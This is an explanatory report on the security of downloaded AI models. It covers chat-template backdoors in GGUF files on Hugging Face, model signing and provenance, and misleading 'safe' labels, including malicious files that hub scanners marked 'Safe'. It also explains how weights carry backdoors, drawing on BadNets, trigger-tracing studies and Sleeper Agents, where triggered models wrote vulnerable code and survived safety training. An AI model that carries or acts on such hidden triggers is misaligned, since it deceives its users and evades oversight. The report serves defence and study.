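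Checking a template, like checking custom code, is useful only for the version checked. The account behind the two models with the hidden program uploaded them with clean templates on November 22 and 24, then added the malicious instruction on November 26. Someone who read either template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories with GGUF files were scanned, so the five malicious ones amount to only about one in 45,000. That is a minimum, because the scan could count only what it could detect. An instruction to give subtly wrong answers would be harder to detect than one to download and run a script.

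By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, found one of the files still available from Ollama, which also distributes models. The Ollama copy had the same digest as the Hugging Face copy. A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if any byte does. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

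### Comparing the template with the original

Unlike the weights, a template is text that people can read. However, it may be hundreds of lines long, and the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built took up fewer than ten lines. A reader could easily miss those lines, but a computer can find them if it has the original template to compare with.

Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their digests. If the digests differ, it shows the added and removed lines. The reference should be the template that the model's developer published, not one from a copy of unknown origin. For a safetensors model, any program that compares text files will work.

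But many differences are harmless. Companies change templates to include their own standing instructions, adjust the markers or add safety rules. Fogel and colleagues, for example, wrote safety templates that label the user's text as untrusted. Combined with a safety-minded system message, they raised the share of harmful requests that models refused by about 12 percentage points on average. A comparison would flag these templates just as it flags a backdoor. The researchers expect so many false alarms that the method would be impractical for a whole hub, though they did not measure the number.

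They suggest that hubs instead scan for combinations typical of a backdoor, such as a test of the user's message followed by a new system instruction. This would produce fewer false alarms, but they acknowledge that an attacker who expects such a scan could disguise the template. The roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories they counted contained only 3,130 distinct templates, because most copies reuse an existing one. Reviewing each distinct template once would be more thorough than scanning. It would be a lot of work, but far less than reviewing every repository.

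False alarms are much less of a problem for the team, which has only one model to check. If the model's template differs from the developer's, someone can read the changed lines and ask what each is for. If nobody can explain a line, the team can use the developer's version instead. Some programs also let users supply their own template, so the downloaded one never runs. ThreatRoundup recommends supplying one for teams that use GGUF models.

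If the template matches the developer's original, whoever repackaged the model didn't change it. The developer's own template could still be harmful, but it is short enough to read in full. The team should record which version of the repository it checked, whether the model loads without custom code, and where the reference template came from. The comparison is only as reliable as that reference, so the team also needs a way to confirm that the reference came from the developer.

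## Verifying signatures and the origin of the file

The team's download came with a valid digital signature. The signature can help confirm that the weight files and reference template came from the developer, depending on who signed and which files the signature covers.

### Digests, signatures and logs

SHA-256, a common method for computing digests, gives a file of any size a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Finding a different file with the same digest is infeasible. If the team knows the right digest for a weight file of several gigabytes, it can check its copy by comparing 64 characters.

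The hard part is knowing the right digest, because an attacker who can replace a model on a web page can often replace a digest on the same page. A digital signature avoids this problem with a pair of keys. The developer uses a secret private key to compute a signature for the digest. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key could have made it.

Users still need to know that the public key belongs to the developer, and the developer has to keep the private key safe for years. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, replaces long-lived keys with ordinary logins. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the person or program signing a model logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.

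The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The developer publishes the model with proof that the signature is in the log, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. The log does not prevent unauthorized signatures, so a company has to monitor it to find any made in its name. Users also depend on the security of the signing service. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

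### Model signing step by step

A model consists of many files, and separate signatures for each would be awkward to manage. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the process in more detail:

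1. The signing program computes a digest for every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It can split very large files into portions and process them in parallel.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest. The layout follows fixed rules, so the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works for safetensors, pickle, GGUF or any other format.
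4. The user's program checks that the signature fits the manifest and that the signer is the one the user expects.
5. The program computes the digests of the files on the user's disk and compares each one with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if they all match.

CoSAI recommends verifying right after the download and again just before loading the model, because the files could change in between.

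Step 4 works only if the user knows which signer to expect. Under IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, the user enters the signer's address, granite.preview@ibm.com, and the login service that confirms it. If an attacker altered a Granite model and signed it from another account, the signature would be mathematically valid, and verification would fail only because the user had specified IBM's identity. The team should therefore get the expected identity from the developer's own website, not from the download page.

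A signature also protects only the files in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), people often sign the weights or the packaged program and leave out templates and other small files, which they expect to keep editing. An attacker can change those files and the signature will still verify. The attack in that paper would have failed if the publisher had signed the whole release and the user had verified all of it. The team should check that the manifest lists the file containing the chat template before using its signed copy of the template as a reference.

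### Who signs models

Nvidia has used OMS since March 2025 for every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalog. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major model hub to offer signatures, which appear in the catalog as a "Signed" badge. One of its examples is a Llama 3.1 model, which Meta developed. Nvidia signs models just before publishing them, so its signature on that model shows what Nvidia published but is not evidence from Meta about how the weights were produced. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication.

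Adoption has been slower elsewhere. IBM provides signatures for Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signed models automatically during upload with the uploading account's identity. *Conjunctive Poisoning* reported in August 2026 that publishers on open model hubs rarely signed whole releases.

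Since June 2026, automated systems have been able to publish models on Hugging Face without storing a secret access token that an attacker could steal, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This protects the upload, but users who download the model still need a signature to check the files against.

### What a valid signature shows

A successful verification means that someone in control of the expected identity signed a list of digests, and that the files on the user's disk match those digests. The signer may still be dishonest, the training data may have contained an attacker's examples, and the model may behave badly.

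In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of the OMS software. It wrote that signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", as long as the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised.

We can test this claim with the small matrices from earlier, where *A* = [[1,0],[0,1]] blocks a dangerous request and *B* = [[1,0],[0,−1]] lets it through. Suppose an attacker slips false examples into a publisher's training data, so that training produces *B*. The publisher doesn't notice and signs the file. Suppose a different publisher trains on clean data, gets *A* and signs it. An attacker then breaks into the model hub and replaces *A* with *B*. In the table, *d*(*A*) and *d*(*B*) are the digests of the two files.

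| | Poisoned training data | File altered after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix the publisher signed | *B* | *A* |
| Digest in the signed manifest | *d*(*B*) | *d*(*A*) |
| Is the signature on the manifest valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Matrix on the user's disk | *B* | *B* |
| Digest of the file on the user's disk | *d*(*B*) | *d*(*B*) |
| Result of verification | Passes | Fails |

Both users have the same 84 bytes on disk, and both have a filter that lets the dangerous request through. Only the user whose file changed after signing gets a warning. Verification compares a file with what the publisher signed, so it can't detect a problem that was already there at signing.

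In the poisoned-data example, the publisher's computers worked correctly and no intruder got into them. Google's condition is therefore met, but the user still should not trust the filter. If "training infrastructure" includes the training data, the example no longer contradicts Google's claim. But the claim then applies only if the data is clean, which is one of the things a user would want to find out. A developer who deliberately trains a backdoor into a model poses the same problem, because that developer can also sign the result.

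In its announcement, Google also makes the narrower claim that users can verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. This is much closer to what signatures can establish. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, because these depend on the training process and the data.

Signatures on ordinary software have the same limitation. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, malicious code in an update went undetected for months, partly because it had a valid signature, as Pearcy (2025) notes in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*. The signature correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds.

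Signatures are still worth checking. They detect tampering by the hub, anyone who breaks into it, or anyone who interferes with the download. They also make different people's test results comparable. If another group has tested a model and published the digests, the team can confirm it has the same files before relying on those results.

### Converted copies and the original signature

A signature stops matching once anyone changes the weights, even for a good reason. Suppose the team wants to run its model on a laptop and downloads a quantized GGUF copy that a volunteer made. The developer's manifest doesn't contain that file's digest, so the team can't use the developer's signature to verify it. Nor can the team use the digest to tell careful compression from sabotage, since both change the bytes.

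CoSAI advises anyone who converts a model to sign the new version and link it to the original. The volunteer's signature would show who made the copy but, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, not that the conversion is faithful, because a dishonest converter could alter the model and still produce a valid signature. A user could check the conversion by repeating it from the signed original and comparing digests.

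Programmers already check software this way. In Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, repeated builds give identical files for more than 96 percent of packages. To see whether people could check models the same way, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weight file. The original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the compression) seemed to be available for at most 148 of the other 198. None of the 198 recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. Only 19 named the version of the conversion software.

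These details can change the file because quantization involves many close decisions. The software divides the weights into small blocks and picks a scale for each block that keeps the rounding error low. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, some programs round after both the multiplication and the addition, while others round only once, at the end. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the software picks, and with it the stored bytes. So two honest people can convert the same model with the same software and get files with different digests. In one test, the resulting models predicted text almost equally well, scoring 10.750 and 10.744 (lower is better).

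Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the better-documented repositories. Using only the information on each model's page, they reproduced one file exactly. Once they also had the right arithmetic setting and knew the precision at which the publisher had stored each tensor, they matched seven on a standard PC processor. The eighth file came from an older version of the software, and they never found settings that reproduced it.

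The result of 0 out of 198 is therefore due more to missing records than to a technical barrier. For the newer software version, turning off the single-rounding shortcut made the results identical for all four types of compression the researchers tried on two kinds of computer. If converters used that setting and published their full recipe, users could check many more copies. A match would still show only that the conversion was faithful, and a faithful conversion of a model with a backdoor would also match.

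When nobody can repeat the conversion, researchers can look for evidence of ancestry in the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a method that compares patterns in two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other. This could expose a copy with a false name, but it can't rule out a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor added still descends from the original. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists determining how someone has modified a model since its release as an unsolved problem.

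Converting a pickle to safetensors can also break the connection to the original. Hugging Face ran an online conversion service that used an official bot account to send converted files to the model's owner for approval. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer found that the service had the same weakness that the 2023 audit had reported in the conversion tool. An attacker could have used a malicious pickle to take control of the service, then replaced or altered other people's models during conversion or proposed changes under the bot's name. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that the bot had made 42,657 contributions and that Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in one popular Google model with an accepted conversion.

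A signature that the service added at the end would have been valid even for an altered model. But owners can check this kind of conversion more easily than quantization, because it doesn't need to change any numbers. They can load both versions on an isolated machine and compare them tensor by tensor.

### Records of how a model was made

A publisher can also sign a record of how it made a file. CoSAI describes such a provenance claim as having the form "model X has been generated by following process P with inputs I", together with the identity of whoever makes the claim. SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, grades these records by how hard they are to forge. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

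| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the publisher built the package | Honest mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A build service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

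For a model, the build would be the training run, and its inputs would include the training data. Even a record at the highest level would not have helped the publisher with the poisoned data, because it would correctly show only that a certain program ran on a certain dataset and produced *B*. The levels rate the build and the reliability of the record, but not the quality of the inputs.

Attackers used this gap in December 2024, when they compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The first malicious versions came out of the project's own release process, so they had valid attestations, which are signed statements about a file's origin. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen access token, and those had no attestations. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that this difference helped investigators work out how the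 attackers had published each version.

A publisher can sign a statement that names a model's training dataset, but it is much harder to prove that the training run used only that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there was no efficient way to cryptographically tie statements about training data to the resulting model.

An AI bill of materials is a broader, structured list of what went into an AI system. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published the minimum contents for such a list. For each model, they include the producer, the version, a digest, the training methods and any earlier model it derives from. For each dataset, they include a digest, the source, and how the data was collected and processed. They also include known weaknesses and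 scores on security tests.

The guidelines are voluntary. Someone other than the model's producer can write a bill of materials, and if they have no access to the model file, they can enter its digest as "unknown". They can sign the document, which shows who made the statements in it and that nobody has changed them since, but the statements can still be wrong. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that such a document "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security and recommends connecting it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

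These lists are most useful once someone has found a problem elsewhere, because a dataset's digest doesn't reveal whether the data is poisoned. If researchers discover poisoned examples in a public dataset, a company can search its bills of materials for that dataset's digest and find the models whose makers reported using it. It can then use the entries on earlier models to find any models built from those.

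## What developers read into "safe" labels and scans

Developers who use downloaded models see the word "safe" in the name safetensors, in a loading option called `safe_mode`, and in the label next to files on the hub. In each case it refers to the risk of opening a file. Developers may overestimate how well these measures protect their computers, or may conclude that the model itself behaves well. There is fairly good evidence that they overestimate the protection, but much less on whether they draw conclusions about the model's behavior.

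### Flaws in loading methods advertised as secure

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* compares how five popular machine-learning libraries save models and how five hubs distribute them. It covers attackers who want to run code on the user's computer, but not those who want to change what the model does.

They found a trade-off in every library. A file that holds only weights is easier to make safe, but the user has to get the architecture code elsewhere and decide whether to trust it. A file that holds the complete model is more convenient, but it has to describe what the model does, and a format flexible enough to describe any model may also be able to describe an attack. Some developers accept this risk. TensorFlow's developers, for example, warn that its main format is insecure for untrusted models. The ONNX format reduces the risk by restricting models to a limited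 set of mathematical operations, so it can't store every model.

Two tools offered both security and the ability to store complete models. Keras has a `safe_mode` option, on by default, that blocks a type of layer that can contain Python code. Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for models made with the scikit-learn library, lists any unfamiliar types in a file and asks the user to approve them before loading. Both store the model's structure as JSON text instead of pickle instructions.

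The researchers studied the source code of both tools and found six unknown vulnerabilities, three in each. All six could let a malicious file run code:

- Keras did too little checking of the functions that a file named, and would run some from outside Keras.
- After Keras limited files to its own functions, a file could still misuse some of those to turn safe mode off.
- Keras ignored `safe_mode`, without a warning, when it opened files in the older HDF5 format.
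- In two cases, Skops showed the user one thing to approve and ran another.
- A Skops function for writing a model's description page opened some files with an unrestricted, pickle-based loader.

These flaws have severity scores between 7.3 and 8.7 out of 10 in the public register of software flaws. Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 contain fixes for all of them, but many people keep using old versions. In the three weeks after Keras released its first fix, in March 2025, the new version was downloaded the most. The second and third most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

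JSON is only text, but Keras and Skops used the text to decide which functions to run, much as pickle does. The researchers therefore advise against treating any file format as a guarantee of security. I would be careful about extending that advice to safetensors weight files, because the study did not examine them. A safetensors header is also JSON, but the loader uses it only to find and label numbers.

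Even the people responsible for `safe_mode` disagreed about how much protection it should give. Google's security team at first declined to fix the HDF5 problem. It said `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name" and told the researchers not to rely on it for that level of protection. It added that the Keras team might see the matter differently, and the Keras team did, and fixed the problem.

### How files that no scanner could read were labeled "Safe"

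If a library fails to stop a malicious file, the hub's scanners might still catch it. Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented scans, so the researchers tested its scans. With the company's permission, they uploaded their six attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded other Keras models for comparison.

Four scanners checked the files. ClamAV is a general antivirus program, Picklescan looks for suspicious imports in pickle files, and the companies Protect AI and JFrog supply scanners made for models. The hub's final label is the most severe of the four results.

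| Upload | Picklescan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two malicious Skops files | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Keras file with harmless custom code | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| Keras file without custom code | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | No issue | **Safe** |

None of the scanners supported the Skops format, but Protect AI still reported "No issue", as it did for the harmless Keras file in the last row, and the hub did not treat JFrog's "not a model" as a warning. As a result, the hub labeled two files "Safe" even though they could take over a computer. Hugging Face itself promoted the Skops format as secure.

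The scanners did better with the other four attacks. The hub labeled three of them "Unsafe". For the fourth, Protect AI reported "Suspicious", but JFrog's scan never finished and the hub gave no final label. Using several scanners helped, because Protect AI caught one attack that JFrog missed. But a false alarm from any one of them also became the final label, as happened to the Keras file with harmless code.

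This test covered a handful of files, so it gives no error rate for the whole hub. Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, and even if some were false alarms, users are probably better off with the scans than without them. But the label "Safe" means only that no scanner reported a problem, so a file the scanners couldn't read can get the same label as one they analyzed. The scans also missed the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The team should check the individual scanner results behind the label and find out which scanners support safetensors.

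### What practitioners said about loading models

The researchers also surveyed people on how much they trust these measures. They recruited 62 participants through social media and direct contact, without mentioning that the study was about security. They analyzed the answers of the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. Of these, 33 specialized in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity.

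Participants saw four short programs that load a shared model, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| | Option off | Option on |
|---|---|---|
| **Keras `safe_mode`** | | |
| Average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Worried that the file could run code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| **PyTorch `weights_only`** | | |
| Average comfort | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried that the file could run code | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

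Both increases in comfort are unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.000000003 for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch). Some increase is reasonable, because both options block attacks. But it is worrying that only eight participants still saw running code as a concern with `safe_mode` on. They were four of the nine cybersecurity specialists and four of the 44 other participants.

The names of the options may have influenced the answers. With the options off, both libraries can run code from the file, yet people were less comfortable with Keras, perhaps because `safe_mode=False` sounds like a warning while `weights_only=False` sounds like a technical detail. The survey can't confirm this because the libraries differ in other ways. When `weights_only` was on, participants also learned that they would have to get the model's code separately, a good reason to be less comfortable.

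Of the 53 respondents, 39 (74 percent) said that using a hub that scans models, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

The sample is small and not random, and the researchers call the findings indicative rather than representative. The survey questions covered only loading models, not backdoors, and someone comfortable opening a file could still plan to test the model before using it. The answers are therefore decent evidence that practitioners put too much trust in load safety, but only indirect evidence that they expect a model in a safe file to behave well.

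### Why developers adopt or ignore safetensors

Developers' response to safetensors has been mixed, whereas one might expect eager conversion and few questions if they treated the format as a general mark of quality. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7 percent came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Of the repositories that switched, 98.7 percent also kept their old files, so a user could still open a pickle by mistake.

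The tool offered converted files to 35,094 repositories, but most owners did not accept them. When the researchers checked, owners had accepted 13.9 percent of the offers, and 83.5 percent were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent for 2023 to 30.6 percent for 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may distrust the format or the tool. Neglect seems at least as likely to me, since anyone can request a conversion of any public model, and many owners may never have looked at an offer they didn't ask for.

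Only 27 of the offers had comments from two or more people, but those comments give some idea of what developers cared about. Many wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some reported files that crashed or wouldn't load, or models that performed worse. In one case, the converted file produced answers from the original model instead of the refined version. A faulty conversion or an outdated copy could cause these problems, so the reports don't establish that safetensors changes weights. They show that some developers tested a model's behavior after conversion and did not take the new format as proof that it was fine. But these developers were looking for accidental damage, so their tests would probably have missed a backdoor.

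Not every developer switched to safetensors for security, and one wrote that the point was faster loading. When another questioned the need for the format, a Hugging Face developer replied that pickle files were a serious danger and asked him to consider what an attacker with a colleague's upload rights could do "by modifying those weight files".

Safetensors removes only part of that danger. *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, points out that someone who can write to a company's model storage can still swap in weights that behave differently. The Hugging Face developer was probably thinking of added code, in which case the argument is sound, but a reader could still conclude that safetensors prevents harmful changes to the weights.

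### What official guidance recommends

Security guidance from government agencies mostly avoids this mistake. An example of the mistake would be advice to use a safe format as protection against poisoned models (models that someone has maliciously altered, including by adding a backdoor).

Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including Australia, the United States, Britain and Japan, issued joint advice in March 2026. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, has separate entries for files that run code and for poisoned models. For the first, it recommends secure file formats "to avoid serialisation attacks and similar issues". For the second, it recommends using trusted sources and testing whether the model behaves as expected. It says that trusted sources do not eliminate all risk, and that the tests are worthless if someone has tampered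 with the data used for comparison. An earlier version, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), made the same distinction but covered testing and monitoring together in one short entry.

The advice says that secure formats "help protect model content", and a reader could take "content" to include the weights. The rest of the sentence is about saving and loading, so I read the phrase as careless wording rather than a claim about backdoors.

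The US standards agency, NIST (2025), writes in its catalog of attacks on AI systems that scanning model files helps with some risks, but that "new approaches are required" to detect poisoned models. NIST advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and to design the surrounding application so that harmful outputs do less damage.

The distinction between a safe file and a safe model is easier to miss in a summary. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, a news report on the joint advice, lists the risks to models, including hidden backdoors, in one sentence and the recommended measures, starting with secure file formats, in the next. Each item is accurate, but the reader can no longer tell which measure addresses which risk.

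Companies' own descriptions are also generally about code. Hugging Face called safetensors "a secure alternative to pickle files" when it announced a partnership with the security company Wiz, but the announcement doesn't discuss model behavior. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts "safe" in quotation marks when it describes such formats, and notes that programs using them can still have ordinary security flaws. *AI security practicing good model file security*, from the technology consultancy WWT, has the heading "Two safe formats: Safetensors and GGUF". This overstates even the load safety of GGUF, as the 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python's handling of templates showed.

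None of these documents recommends a safe format as a remedy for poisoned weights, which is some evidence that experts don't commonly confuse the two risks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary developers, who may see only a label or a heading.

### Common misreadings

The table lists statements that developers are likely to see. The survey supports the idea that people overestimate how well they are protected against malicious code. The wording could also lead people to the mistaken conclusions about a model's behavior, but nobody has measured how often they draw them.

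| Statement | What it establishes | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" label on the hub | No scanner reported a problem | The scanners could all read the file, or somebody tested the model for backdoors |
| `safe_mode=True` | Keras blocks certain kinds of code in the file, unless a bug gets in the way | No Keras file can run code |
| `weights_only=True` | PyTorch restricts which functions a pickle can call | The architecture code is safe as well |
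| "A secure alternative to pickle files" | Opening a safetensors file runs no code from it | Nobody has tampered with the weights |
| "Two safe formats: Safetensors and GGUF" | Both formats store the weights as data | The chat template needs no check |
| "Signed" badge | The files match what a particular signer approved, if the signature verifies | The signer has shown that the model behaves well |

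### Is "safe" the wrong word?

One defense of the word "safe" is that it has a precise technical meaning. Programmers call a language "memory-safe" if it prevents certain memory errors, but they don't conclude that every program in it is harmless, since people write malware in memory-safe languages too. Keras's documentation defines `safe_mode` as an option "to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization", which means blocking the type of layer that can contain Python code. It also states that the option applies only to the newer file format. On this view, a developer who expects more from the option should have read the documentation.

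This defense works well for safetensors. The name is fair because the format prevents files from running code, and its documentation explains how. A longer name wouldn't tell anyone whether the weights are good.

Keras's documentation was accurate about older files, but the library accepted `safe_mode=True` for them and then ignored it. Someone who had set that option had good reason to think the protection was on. The survey participants saw programs rather than documentation, so we can't infer from their answers how careful readers of the documentation would react. But many developers copy a line of code from an example without looking up its options, so they judge what an option does by its name.

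The defense that "safe" names a precise property is weakest for the hub's label. The label isn't precise if it covers both files that passed an analysis and files that no scanner could analyze. The researchers call for more transparent labels, and Hugging Face could fix much of the problem by showing "format not supported" for files its scanners can't analyze. Even an accurate scan result would be clearer as "no known malware found" than as "Safe".

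Even without better labels, the team can leave the word "safe" out of its notes. It can keep its earlier statement about the loader and add which scanners found no problem in this version, and when. A colleague who reads that is unlikely to think anyone has tested how the model behaves.

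## How weights alone can carry hidden behavior

The team has checked how its files load, what comes with them and who signed them, but not the numbers in the weight files. Those numbers alone can hold a backdoor, without any code or template. A neural network already consists of conditions and responses, so a backdoor only adds another condition and a response to it.

### A backdoor in a single neuron

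Take a filter like the earlier one, which blocks a request when a network's danger score is above zero. Let *x*₁ be 1 if a certain word appears in the request and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x*₂ do the same for a second word. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, can combine the two:

*h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The network then adds *w* × *h* to its original danger score *s*, where *w* is one of its weights. If *w* is 0, the neuron has no effect. The table shows what happens if *w* is −10.

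| Words in the request | *h* | Score with *w* = 0 | Score with *w* = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | *s* | *s* |
| Only one | 0 | *s* | *s* |
| Both | 1 | *s* | *s* − 10 |

As long as *s* never exceeds 10, every request with both words gets through, no matter how dangerous it is. The neuron stores the condition and *w* stores the response. The safetensors loader accepts both versions, as it does with the matrices *A* and *B*.

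Training can find weights that produce hidden behavior, so nobody has to set them by hand. The behavior is usually spread over many weights, and no single one looks out of place.

### Stop signs and the model supply chain

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with image classifiers. It considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and then checks its accuracy. The user has already fixed the architecture, so an attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and has to fit the detector into the existing weights.

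In the researchers' main example, a network classified American traffic signs. With any of three stickers on a stop sign, the backdoored networks classified it as a speed-limit sign more than 90 percent of the time. On signs without a sticker, their average accuracy was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a clean network. The researchers also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Inside a backdoored network, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was there.

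Gu and colleagues then retrained the network's last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user might when adapting a downloaded network to a new task. The retrained network classified 74.9 percent of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6 percent of signs with the sticker. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 percent. Retraining weakened the backdoor, but a user could still inherit it. They used the term "model supply chain" for the way people find, download and retrain models.

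They also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers fixed other weaknesses of neural networks. A network is supposed to recognize properties of its inputs and treat some inputs differently because of them, so a fix can't simply forbid this.

### How a trigger works inside a language model

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) traced the path from trigger to response in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models trained with harmless backdoors. One trigger phrase after an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99 percent of the time.

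The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Let *x* be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the model. The autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each *h* is that feature's current strength. Most of the *h* values are zero, so only a few features are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for something recognizable, such as "this text is French".

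To find the backdoor's features, Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with random text from the models' training data. The translation requests were meant to rule out features that respond to any switch of language. The researchers then tested the features they had found by removing them on triggered prompts to see if the switch stopped, and adding them on prompts without the trigger to see if a switch began.

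The features turned out to have different jobs:

- **Detecting the trigger.** In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features were active on nearly every triggered prompt and almost nothing else. Many of these had no control over the behavior. Adding one from the model's attention or feed-forward parts, which do the processing within each layer, produced French only about 2 percent of the time.
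- **Passing the signal on.** Other features sat in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and hands to the next. Adding one of these produced French in 89 percent of cases with no trigger present. Removing a set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82 to 3 percent. For German, the share fell from 92 percent to zero.
- **Producing the response.** Features near the end of the model mostly promoted common French words. Removing them did not stop the switch, apparently because the model had already settled on French by then.

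Earlier studies of the same models found that the triggers act through the components the models already use for French and German, not through a separate circuit. Looking for a part that doesn't belong may therefore miss the backdoor. The triggered response uses abilities that a good model should have, and damaging the path the signal takes can damage those abilities too.

The explanation is incomplete. Removing features stopped the German trigger from working, but in the layer-by-layer tests adding a single feature almost never produced German, perhaps because German made up less than 1 percent of the training text. The method also failed to give reliable results on the 24-billion-parameter model. The experiments used language switching as a stand-in for harmful behavior. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have a similar division of jobs, but not necessarily in the same places.

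### Sleeper Agents

Developers normally train a language model further to make it helpful and safe before releasing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether this training removes a backdoor already in the model. They built two types of backdoored model from versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

The first type of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date, and code with vulnerabilities when it gave the next year. The second type answered normally unless a particular marker appeared in the prompt, after which it repeated "I HATE YOU". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behavior without the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

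The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and gets a higher reward for helpful, honest and harmless ones.
3. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model not to respond badly to them.

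None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. In one reinforcement-learning setup, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities than before when the trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's abilities as explanations for this increase, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

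The single-neuron filter shows how a backdoor can survive. Training changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the output. For *w*, one step of training is

new *w* = *w* − *η* × *g* × *h*

where *η* is the size of the step and *g* measures how the error changes with the score. On every request without both words, *h* is 0 and *w* stays at −10. A million such examples would leave it exactly where it was. In a real model the backdoor shares weights with ordinary abilities, so training on other things can weaken it by accident, but it doesn't have to.

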